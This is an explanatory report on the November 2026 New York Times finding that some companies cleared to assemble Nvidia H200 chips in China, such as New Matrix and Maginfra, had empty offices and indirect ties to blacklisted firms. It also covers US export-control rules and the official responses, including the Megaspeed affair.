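# Responses to the November 2026 Report That Approved Nvidia Chip Buyers in China Looked Like Fronts

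## How could a Chinese company get permission to buy a restricted Nvidia chip?

The H200 is a data-center chip designed by the American company Nvidia for training and running AI models. Sending one to China requires an export license, which is the US government's permission to ship a controlled item to a named recipient, usually with a quantity limit and conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who gets these licenses and enforces the export controls. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licenses to send chips of this class to China. It then began to judge H200 applications case by case, and over the next ten months it cleared a growing number of Chinese companies to buy the chip.

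On November 7, 2026, The New York Times reported that two of those companies had empty offices at their listed addresses, and that several had ties to Chinese firms under US restrictions. According to a summary of the investigation, Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), two analysts told the paper that one of the companies may be a front, a company that obtains goods for another party and conceals that party's involvement. No government has determined that it is one.

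### The chip and the restrictions on it

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is older than its Blackwell and Rubin lines, but it is much more powerful than the H20, the Nvidia chip that Washington had previously allowed into China. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, by the German research institute MERICS, rates it at more than six times the H20's power.

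The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in 2022, and BIS added several rounds of rules in later years. One aim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, was to thwart China's policy of "military-civil fusion", through which the state seeks to use commercial advances in semiconductors and AI for military purposes. That policy makes the buyer's identity important, because the same H200 can train a shopping assistant or a military model, and a civilian company can pass the chip on.

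President Trump changed course on December 8, 2025, when he wrote on Truth Social that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", as DW reported. The government had proposed a 15 percent share in August. According to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, administration officials regarded the decision as a compromise between selling China Blackwell chips, which Trump had declined to allow, and sending no American chips, which they believed would help the Chinese company Huawei sell its own. Trump did not say how many H200s Nvidia could ship, under what conditions, or who would count as an approved customer.

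### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the conditions five weeks later, in a regulation that took effect on January 15, 2026. For chips below two thresholds, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse an application, with case-by-case review, under which they judge each application on its merits. A chip's "total processing performance", its peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, must be less than 21,000. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory chips, must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named the H200 and AMD's rival MI325X as qualifying examples, and it expected the change to bring about 100 more license applications a year.

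Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other agencies that review applications can still refuse one that meets every condition. The new policy applies only to chips exported from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from any third country, for transfers between parties inside China, and for exports to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere.

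To get the more lenient review, the exporter has to make nine certifications, several of which protect American customers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. Shipments to China and Macau are also capped at half of the shipments to US customers. BIS measured this by product shipped in the preamble and by total processing performance in the binding text, but the two measures should give the same answer for a single model of chip, since every unit has the same score. US shipments are counted from the date the chip first went on sale there, so the cap for an established product like the H200 was high from the start. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that, with AMD's MI325X included, China could acquire computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s.

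Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory must also confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and hold no financial stake in any party to the deal. It may test only a representative sample of a batch, which it picks itself.

The remaining conditions concern the recipient, and they matter most for the events of November. The exporter must do the following:

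- confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end use or end user, nor for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles;
- confirm that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List (Commerce's list of restricted foreign parties) or under certain financial sanctions, and that no such party will get remote access, meaning use of the chips over a network;
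- obtain from the "ultimate consignee", the company that receives the chips abroad, a description of how it screens its own customers, and pass this on to BIS;
- list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and those whose parent companies have their headquarters there;
- describe the physical security at the recipient's site.

If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will give the weights (the numbers that make up a finished AI model) of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license.

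The safeguards on the chip are stronger than those on the buyer. An outside laboratory measures the chip, while the evidence about the buyer is mostly paperwork, much of which the exporter gets from the buyer. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications using "any methods it deems appropriate", so its checks could be thorough or light. The certifications don't require Nvidia or BIS to visit the recipient's address before the chips ship.

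### From a factory in Taiwan to a data center in China

TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan. BIS gave TSMC no role in vetting Chinese customers. An H200 meant for a Chinese internet company goes to the United States first, because shipping it straight from Taiwan to China would count as an export from abroad, for which the presumption of denial still holds.

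As the applicant, Nvidia is the first party required to look into the recipient. It collects information about military use, customer screening, remote users and site security, and files it with BIS. BIS will also consider an application if Nvidia promises to provide the certification before export. BIS and the reviewing agencies then decide whether to grant the license. They are the only officials in the process whose job is to judge whether the buyer is acceptable, and they can ask for more information than Nvidia has supplied.

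When the chip enters the United States, the importer owes a tariff of 25 percent of its value, which is how the government collects the share that Trump announced in December. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, a proclamation that Trump signed on January 14, imposes the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a law on imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial products, and public agencies. The tariff therefore falls on chips "not intended for use in the United States", as the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* puts it. Importers can often get a refund, known as drawback, on goods that they later export, but the proclamation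 rules that out, so they owe the full tariff even on a chip brought in only for testing. Critics in Congress call the arrangement an unconstitutional tax on exports. Customs and Border Protection, which administers the tariff, has to establish what an imported chip is for, but the proclamation does not task it with vetting the foreign buyer.

The chip then goes to the laboratory, which under the rule confirms only technical matters, such as processing performance, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. It does not check who will get the chip, so a chip bound for a shell company could pass. Two public descriptions of this step could suggest that it does cover the buyer. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described it as verifying the product's "performance and security", and two leading Democrats in Congress called it a "security review" in a letter that the Senate Finance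 Committee (2026) published on November 12.

Once the license is granted and the chip has passed the test, Nvidia can export it either directly to the company that will use it or to a server assembler, which builds chips into complete AI computers. Lenovo was offering H200 servers to Chinese customers in 2026, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*. An assembler may handle large numbers of chips without running a model on any of them. The ban on Entity List parties applies to assemblers because they are parties to the transaction, but BIS did not write separate duties for them. The conditions on site security and customer screening apply to the "ultimate consignee", and how far they also apply to an assembler depends on how the application describes each company's role. To sell its servers to a buyer outside the license,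 an assembler would need new permission for a transfer inside China, and BIS presumes that it will deny such requests.

Chinese companies also need their own government's approval to import the chips. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, approves server orders case by case, and companies have to say how many chips they want and why. Its officials are trying to protect China's chip industry and manage the country's dependence on foreign technology, so they have no reason to check whether a buyer meets US requirements.

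Once the servers are running, a recipient that rents out computing power is supposed to screen its customers and keep barred parties off the machines. BIS can carry out end-use checks, in which officials try to confirm that goods are where they should be. It also keeps an Unverified List of companies for which it could not complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control. Much still depends on the recipient being the company it claimed to be on the application.

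### Two lists, and the treatment of owners

The US government keeps two easily confused lists of Chinese companies. One of them, the Commerce Department's Entity List, names foreign parties to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), a rule on companies owned by listed parties, describes how the list works. A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury can add a company by majority vote if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote. An exporter cannot certify an H200 deal that involves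 a listed party, so the application faces the presumption of denial.

The Pentagon list names "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, as Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law requires. A company can qualify through its connections to the People's Liberation Army or as a contributor to military-civil fusion, and affiliation with a Chinese ministry may be enough to count as a contributor. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026), explains that being listed does not in itself prohibit exports to a company or any other private transaction with it. The main legal consequences concern the Pentagon's own purchasing. However, BIS has treated a company's presence on an earlier Pentagon list as a "red flag" that obliges the exporter to check more carefully whether the company is a military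 end user.

A company can therefore be on the Pentagon list and hold approval to buy H200s. Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's best-known firms, are in this position. The Pentagon added both to its list in June 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Alibaba had been cleared to buy the chips by May, and Baidu was among the cleared companies in November. One department had labeled them military companies while another allowed them to buy restricted chips. The two decisions were legally compatible because "Chinese military company" and "military end user" have different definitions.

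For most of its history, BIS applied a "legally distinct" standard to companies that were on neither list but had ties to a listed company. The restrictions covered a listed company's branches, even those trading under another name, but not subsidiaries with their own legal identity unless BIS listed them separately. In the 2025 rule, BIS acknowledged that this standard could enable "the creation of new foreign companies to evade Entity List restrictions".

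That rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, was meant to close the gap. It automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. BIS also warned exporters to treat a significant minority stake or overlapping board members as a red flag that called for more investigation. But BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, about six weeks after issuing it. The suspension was part of a trade truce with China, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). It was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged it to January 10, 2027. BIS filed that notice on November 5, two days before the Times published its findings, so the extension was not a reaction to them.

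The older standard thus applied to every H200 license that BIS granted in 2026. Under that standard, a listed company's subsidiary can sometimes buy ordinary goods without a license, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* points out. But every Chinese buyer needs a license for the H200, regardless of who owns the buyer, and BIS can examine each one. The suspension changed what an exporter can certify when applying. With the Affiliates Rule in force, an exporter could not certify a sale to a company that a listed firm half owned. Without it, the exporter can truthfully certify that no party is on the Entity List even if a listed firm owns the buyer outright, as long as the buyer is a separate legal entity. BIS can still refuse the license because of the ownership, but the rules no longer require it to.

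Even the Affiliates Rule counted only shares that listed parties held, so its 50 percent test would not cover a company owned by private individuals who also had interests in a listed firm's other businesses. Such ties would at most have raised a red flag, and BIS did not say in the extension notice whether its warning about minority stakes and shared directors still applied.

### Approvals up to November 2026

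The US approved sales well before any chips were delivered. After BIS issued its rule in January, Chinese customs authorities told Nvidia that the chips could not enter the country, Asia Times reported. By mid-May, when Trump met Xi in Beijing, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, for up to 75,000 chips each. None had received any because Chinese authorities had signaled companies to hold off, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to Chinese Tech Giants, Deliveries Still Stalled*. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that drew on press reports, listed the distributors Lenovo and Foxconn among the approved buyers, so the program included companies that would handle chips for others early on.

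Beijing loosened its position in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relayed a report that leading AI companies would be allowed to buy a limited number of chips, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments" under the licenses and called the quantity "trivial". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) still put the number of approved companies at around ten.

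Larger deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported, however, that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland.

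The number of approved companies had also grown by November, when people familiar with the approvals told the Times that BIS had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle the H200. That figure is not strictly comparable with the ten companies reported in May, because press reports mostly described those ten as buyers. Some outlets were still repeating the lower number in mid-November. The new companies included Baidu, the carmaker BYD and Tesla's Shanghai operation. Each had approval for tens of thousands of chips, and none had yet received its full quota.

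## What did the November 7 report find, and does it show that the buyers were fronts?

The New York Times looked for some of the roughly two dozen companies that BIS had cleared and found no sign of a business at two listed addresses. One of those two companies, New Matrix, also had owners with links to an investment firm on the Entity List. These findings raise serious doubts about how well BIS checked the companies it approved, but they do not show that either company was a front. The two companies were also not buyers in the ordinary sense, because BIS had cleared them to assemble H200s into servers, which assemblers normally do for someone else.

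### New Matrix

New Matrix's listed address is in a recently built industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher found "a hollow gray shell" there, with wires hanging from the ceiling where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list the company, according to *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (2026), the Turkish translation of their article. Staff at the park's property management office told the reporters they had no record of the company.

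The company was 17 months old and had little online presence. On November 6 its website showed no employees, job openings or company history, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), an automated digest of the coverage.

The Commerce Department had approved New Matrix earlier in 2026 to build H200s into AI computers. In the coverage, AiSeek did not find the number of chips the company could handle, the name of the customer for the finished servers, or any report of a completed delivery.

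The link to the Entity List came from Chinese corporate records. Two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in the records of other businesses linked to the private equity firm Wise Road and its founder, Li Bin, Times of AI reported. Commerce added Wise Road to the list in 2024, saying the firm had helped the Chinese government acquire companies with strategically sensitive chip technology. Li also chairs Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese semiconductor group. One of its subsidiaries, New H3C Semiconductor Technologies, has been on the list since 2021 over work with the Chinese military.

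The reported link is therefore indirect. New Matrix's owners appear in the paperwork of other companies connected to Wise Road, but neither Wise Road nor Li is reported to own shares in New Matrix. Times of AI does not specify whether the owners are shareholders, directors or something else in those companies.

### Maginfra and its links to Inspur

Maginfra came to public attention in September 2026, when the Times investigated Inspur, China's largest server maker. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that BIS had put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023 for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernization. For its investigation, the Times examined thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, and sent reporters to sites in China, Southeast Asia and California, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained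 access to America's latest AI chip tech*.

Much of that investigation concerned Aivres, Inspur's California affiliate. After the listing, the business changed its name from Inspur to Aivres but kept the same offices and staff. From April 2024 to February 2026, it shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology to Southeast Asia, and computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that. BIS added six other Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List in March 2025, but not Aivres. Asia Times, citing a Wall Street Journal report, noted that Inspur held only a 33 percent stake in Aivres.

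Maginfra, a company in another part of the supply chain, imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia in six months, according to *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026), a summary in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. More than 1,500 of those servers were priced like high-end AI equipment. In November 2025, Maginfra signed a $165 million contract to sell high-performance computing technology to a unit of a Chinese state-owned bank. The Times also found that Chinese universities, some involved in defense research, had sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur had built with advanced chips.

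Maginfra has no direct connection to Inspur formally, but it has a state-owned background and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several of the inventors on its patents used to work for Inspur. William George, head of research at the trade-data company ImportGenius, told the Times that the signs made it hard not to think of a state-backed network for getting around export controls.

AiSeek reported that BIS licensed Maginfra to assemble H200s into servers for another customer. A Times of AI reporter found a deserted office at the company's listed address, with unused furniture in a locked room. Neither AiSeek nor Times of AI gives a number of H200s for Maginfra or reports that it received any. The servers from Malaysia do not count as deliveries under this license, because BIS's January rule opened case-by-case review only to chips exported from the United States.

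### Yindun and Jiatang

The November report described two other approved companies, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, as having ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. The reporters' finding of empty premises applied only to New Matrix and Maginfra.

Times of AI does not specify whether BIS cleared Yindun and Jiatang to buy H200s or only to handle them, how many chips each could have, or how large the ownership stakes were. The size of the stakes matters because an ownership tie could mean anything from a military supplier holding 5 percent of the company to one controlling it outright. Even control would not automatically have ruled out a license, since a military supplier is not always a "military end user". For these two companies, whether BIS knew about the owners and accepted them matters more than whether the companies were hiding someone.

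### From an empty office to a front

An assembler's business is building servers for customers, so it openly handles chips for other companies. Calling New Matrix or Maginfra a front therefore means suspecting that someone BIS had not been told about controlled the company or would get the servers.

The empty offices are weak evidence that the buyers were fronts. A young company may register an address before it fits out the rooms, which is plausible in a park as new as the one in Beijing. Maginfra may have moved and left an old address on file. Plenty of companies register in one place and work in another. It is harder to explain why the property managers had no record of New Matrix, although the company could have dealt directly with the building's owner or leased space through someone else.

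The reporters found little evidence that New Matrix existed in China at all, which is more troubling given the work BIS approved. An investment company can exist on paper, but assembling AI servers takes a factory, technicians and test equipment. New Matrix might have planned to use another company's factory, in which case it would matter whose factory it was and whether BIS knew.

The empty room is weaker evidence against Maginfra. The company imported $700 million worth of servers in six months, so it was clearly doing business somewhere and was not an empty shell. But a front can also be a real, busy company, and Maginfra's large trade doesn't show whom it was working for.

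The ownership records are more informative than the offices, but they could also have an innocent explanation. Private equity firms and their partners invest in many companies, so two of New Matrix's main owners could appear in the records of a company connected to Wise Road without taking instructions from Wise Road. They might, for example, hold a small stake in a business that Wise Road also backed. Pure coincidence is less likely because two owners appear in the records, not just one. There is little doubt that they influence New Matrix, since they are among its main owners, but the reporting does not establish how closely they work with Wise Road.

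New Matrix was founded in June 2025, seventeen months before the report. This was after Commerce listed Wise Road, which is consistent with someone setting up an unlisted substitute for a listed firm, but also with someone simply starting a server business that year. It was also about six months before Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, so the founders are unlikely to have set up the company specifically to get H200 licenses.

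Wise Road's place on the Entity List would make any hidden relationship more serious, but it is not evidence that one exists. Wise Road was listed for helping China acquire chip companies, not for buying AI servers. Li's position at Tsinghua Unigroup might provide a motive, since the H3C business associated with the group makes servers and one H3C company is also on the list. But the link from Tsinghua Unigroup to New Matrix runs through Li, Wise Road, the companies connected to it and finally the shared owners, and the reporting does not establish control at any of these steps.

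A tie to a blacklisted firm did not in itself bar a company from H200 sales while the Affiliates Rule was suspended. But US law forbids any company in the world from buying restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted one, as Eastern Mirror noted in its summary of the September investigation. The legal question is whether New Matrix or Maginfra was acting for a blacklisted party, and shared owners or former employees are only indirect evidence of that.

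Two analysts who reviewed company records and other Chinese-language material told the Times that New Matrix may be a front for businesses associated with Wise Road. Their opinion deserves some weight because people who study such networks can recognize patterns that others miss. But they were interpreting much the same kind of records that the reporters used, so their opinion should not count as separate evidence. Neither summary of their comments mentions an order from Wise Road, a payment or a transfer of chips.

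Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, said in the report that she had "a ton of concerns" that Commerce and Nvidia were not doing enough to ensure that companies followed the terms of their licenses. Her criticism of the checks could be correct even if New Matrix turned out to be a legitimate start-up.

Precedents also make the suspicion more plausible than it would be in most industries. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* relays earlier Times reporting on new companies set up to trade restricted chips, with one deal worth $103 million. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise has accused Inspur in court of renaming US subsidiaries to keep trading after its listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *HP Enterprise sues China's Inspur for patent infringement*. The allegation comes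 from a rival in a patent case, but it fits what the Times reported about Aivres. Inspur's structure also makes outside checks difficult. In 2023 it directly owned shares in about 30 companies, some of which owned dozens more, and three layers of companies separated it from its joint venture with Cisco, the Taipei Times reported.

The companies in the report may not be typical, because reporters tend to write about the strangest ones they find. BIS has not published the full list of approved companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the others have ordinary offices and uncontroversial owners. Even so, two odd addresses among two dozen companies would be a lot for a program that is supposed to examine each application on its merits.

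The evidence of a hidden relationship is stronger for Maginfra than for New Matrix. Maginfra's location, inventors and products all suggest a link to Inspur, and the Times also had shipping records, contracts and a visit to an office. Former Inspur engineers could have started an independent company near their old employer, as often happens in the technology industry. That would be a weaker explanation for the university servers if Maginfra and Inspur built them jointly, but the summary in 自由時報 does not make clear whether they did. Even a close relationship with Inspur would not show that Maginfra's H200s were meant for Inspur.

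A missing office and an indirect ownership link make it reasonable to suspect that New Matrix was a front. As of November 8, no one had been charged, and there was no public evidence that H200s approved for New Matrix had gone to anyone who should not have them, according to 彭's *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (2026), an article for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. The company could not have passed on any chips if it had not yet received them.

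### How later accounts overstated the findings

Several retellings made the story sound more certain or more dramatic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, both companies with empty offices had approval "to purchase" H200s, and their executives often had links to sanctioned firms. In fact, the approvals were for assembly, and the link Times of AI describes for New Matrix is through its owners. The distinction between buying and assembling matters because a buyer with no premises has nowhere to run the chips, while an assembler is supposed to send them on to a customer.

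New Matrix's address is in Beijing, and nobody has reported that it has a plant in the United States, but the headline of the Newtalk article placed an empty "shell" at the company's "US plant". In the article itself, 彭 gives the Beijing address and describes the front theory as speculation by analysts that no government has confirmed.

Coverage of the September investigation changed in a similar way. Eastern Mirror wrote that Inspur had supplied at least $5.6 billion worth of AI chips "from the US to China". 自由時報 and Asia Times gave that figure for exports of advanced technology to Southeast Asia, where data centers provided computing power to Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Some of the servers ended up in China, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Asia Times cites, but not necessarily all $5.6 billion worth. Remote access to chips in Malaysia raises different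 legal questions from bringing the chips into China.

The September article also mentioned Megaspeed, the company in the separate scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, and some outlets covered that scandal alongside the November findings. The case that New Matrix was a front depends on the company's premises, its owners and the two analysts' reading of the records, not on anything about Megaspeed.

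### What evidence would settle it

The license application would resolve many of the open questions. It should identify New Matrix's customer, the site where the servers would go and the company's role in the sale. If New Matrix had told BIS about a working factory elsewhere and named a customer that BIS had vetted, the empty shell in Beijing would be little more than an outdated or premature address. If the application listed that building as the place of assembly, either the application or the review would be seriously flawed. Even a seemingly complete application wouldn't rule out a front, because applicants can omit a backer they want to hide.

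To find out who really controls New Matrix, investigators would need to know who provided its starting capital, who would finance the chips and who makes its decisions. Loans from Wise Road, or an agreement under which the owners held their shares for someone else, would be much better evidence of outside control than names that recur in corporate filings. A factory lease, a payroll and orders for server parts would suggest that the owners were building a real company, although the owners would still need to show that it was independent.

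Once deliveries had begun, the most direct test would be to check where the chips were. An inspector could trace each batch from the assembler to the customer named in the license, then check that the servers were there and that no barred party was using them over a network. If H200s were found at Inspur or a company connected to Wise Road without BIS's permission, that would be much stronger evidence of a front than an empty office.

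It is not clear that anyone had done such checks. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House members in a closed-door hearing that he was not sure whether Nvidia had inspected H200s after delivering them to China, according to DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA法務長坦言H200輸中後流向難掌握 是否流入浪潮、新華三仍須確認* (2026). It was also unconfirmed whether any of the chips had reached Inspur or H3C. New Matrix did not answer the Times's questions. BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, but it did not publicly explain how New Matrix had passed.

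## How did the Commerce Department and the White House respond?

The Commerce Department responded to the November 7 report with a general defense of how it reviews license applications. Three news searches for New Matrix on December 6, 2026 found no official who had addressed the company by name or announced a review of its approval. The searches did not cover Maginfra separately. Two days after the report, the Times published another story about Commerce, on its handling of Megaspeed, a suspected chip smuggler. The public dispute among Trump's officials that week was about Megaspeed and barely concerned the approved H200 buyers.

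### BIS's reply to the report

A BIS spokesman told the Times that the bureau reviews all applications carefully for national security risks. According to Times of AI, he also said that BIS had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026.

Neither figure is good evidence of how well BIS vets buyers. BIS fines exporters after a violation, often years after the shipment, while vetting is meant to stop a bad sale before it happens. The 2025 penalties also cannot reflect how well BIS examined H200 buyers, because it began judging H200 applications case by case only in January 2026.

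The new officers are more relevant, because enforcement staff can check where chips have gone. BIS could plausibly inspect all of the approved companies, since there are only about two dozen. American officials need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation for such checks in China, so they could not have turned up at New Matrix's building as the reporters did. But they could still have looked up the company's owners in Chinese corporate records, which is how the Times found the links to Wise Road.

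Other numbers would have been a better response to the report, such as how many H200 applications BIS had refused, how many approved companies its staff had visited, or how often other departments had objected to a buyer. BIS has a legal reason to say little about any one company, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally requires Commerce to keep information from license applications confidential unless the secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. But totals would not have revealed any company's information. BIS can also suspend or revoke a license without announcing it, so it may have privately re-examined New Matrix.

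Part of the criticism from Liza Tobin, the former White House China director, concerned whether companies follow the terms of their licenses after approval. Checking this is enforcement work, so the 90 new officers are a better answer to Tobin than to the question of how New Matrix got approved. To answer her properly, though, BIS would have to show that some of those officers had inspected H200s in China, not just that it had hired them.

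Tom's Hardware raised the concern that Commerce was rubber-stamping applications. Two empty offices among two dozen companies would be consistent with that, but also with officials reading the paperwork closely and never checking the addresses, which the January rule allowed.

On November 16, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) similarly cited their enforcement record in a joint statement about Megaspeed. They wrote that under Trump, prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. That is a substantial record against smuggling, but those defendants allegedly evaded the licensing system, while New Matrix and Maginfra got approvals through it.

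The two departments also described the penalties in export control cases as "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". They did not explain what they were comparing. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, while Biden was president, so the $324 million in penalties from 2025 cannot be eighteen times the total for Biden's term. It could be eighteen times the total for a single year, if BIS imposed about $18 million in penalties that year.

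### Claims that Kessler hurried the approvals

A November article in The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, challenged BIS's assurance more directly. It reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had in recent months pressured staff to speed up the approval of H200 sales, citing three unnamed people who it said had knowledge of the matter.

The claim has three sources, but readers cannot tell how close they were to the licensing work or whether they had a grievance against Kessler. The claim and BIS's statement that it reviews every application carefully could both be true. Trump had announced the sales in December 2025, and an agency head may reasonably push staff to finish work the president has promised. The pressure would be more serious if it led staff to skip checks or drop objections.

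If it did, that would help explain how a company whose address was an empty shell was approved. But the claim is about H200 sales to China in general, and it does not establish that anyone rushed the applications involving New Matrix or Maginfra.

Kessler testified in July that few H200s had reached China, Quaggin reported. Beijing was holding up deliveries at the time, so the low number, though it may have sounded reassuring, was not a sign of strict American vetting.

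### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a data-center company in Singapore, has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to Catalini and Rugaber's Associated Press story *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split*. US investigators suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China. A separate issue is that Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely through firms like Megaspeed.

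The company denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" that it had illicitly shipped chips to China, and on November 12, 2026 it promised to work "constructively and transparently" with the US government, according to an earlier version of Catalini and Rugaber's AP story, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

The affair became a national scandal because of Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed. The Times reported that US intelligence suspects her of being a Chinese spy, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after reports that he had had an affair with her. China has denied the allegations of spying.

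Stronger evidence that restricted chips had reached China appeared on December 2. Times reporters found that nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips had ended up at three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The chips included H100s, H200s and 28 of the newer Blackwell chips, which Trump had declined to let Nvidia sell to China. Some records linked the companies to Alice Huang's family network. The finding makes it harder to believe that no chips were diverted, but it does not by itself establish who sent the servers, and it has no direct bearing on New Matrix or Maginfra.

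The Megaspeed affair and the November 7 report concern different weaknesses in export controls, and fixing one would not fix the other. Megaspeed bought chips as a customer in Singapore, and the suspicion is that someone then moved them to China without permission, whereas New Matrix and Maginfra had permission. The two cases overlap mainly in the officials involved, since BIS, under Kessler, was responsible for both the Megaspeed inquiry and the H200 licenses.

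### Why Commerce's inquiry stopped

Commerce and Justice described the inquiry in their joint statement. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

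The Times gave a less flattering account of what happened after the inspection. Commerce's investigators were "deep into a monthslong investigation" when their work suddenly stopped, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel had contacted them in August 2025 and cited permission from Kessler, and the Justice Department later requested and took over the case. This account comes from unnamed officials, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

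Commerce said it had acted "strictly by the book", and a person familiar with BIS's investigation denied to the AP that Nvidia had intervened. Later coverage tended to pick one explanation for the halt. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) emphasized Nvidia's role, while *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasized the prosecutors' role.

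Both explanations could be partly true. Regulators often hold off on their own questioning when prosecutors open a criminal case, to avoid interfering with it. Company lawyers also commonly talk to investigators who have asked the company for records, but it would be less common for a lawyer to arrive with permission from the investigators' boss and for the investigators to stop work as a result.

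The date of the Justice Department's request would help settle the matter. If prosecutors asked for the case before August 2025, the lawyer's call probably made little difference. The Times's account would look much stronger if Commerce's investigators stopped in August and the request came weeks later. The two departments said in their joint statement that the handover came after the June inspection, but they did not give a month. They said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in public reporting but did not identify any, and they mentioned neither Kessler nor the general counsel's call.

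Some former Commerce officials described Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's tenure as one of "chaos" and "micromanaging" and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. The allegation supports the idea of a wider problem at Commerce, although it concerns smuggling and not the review of license applications.

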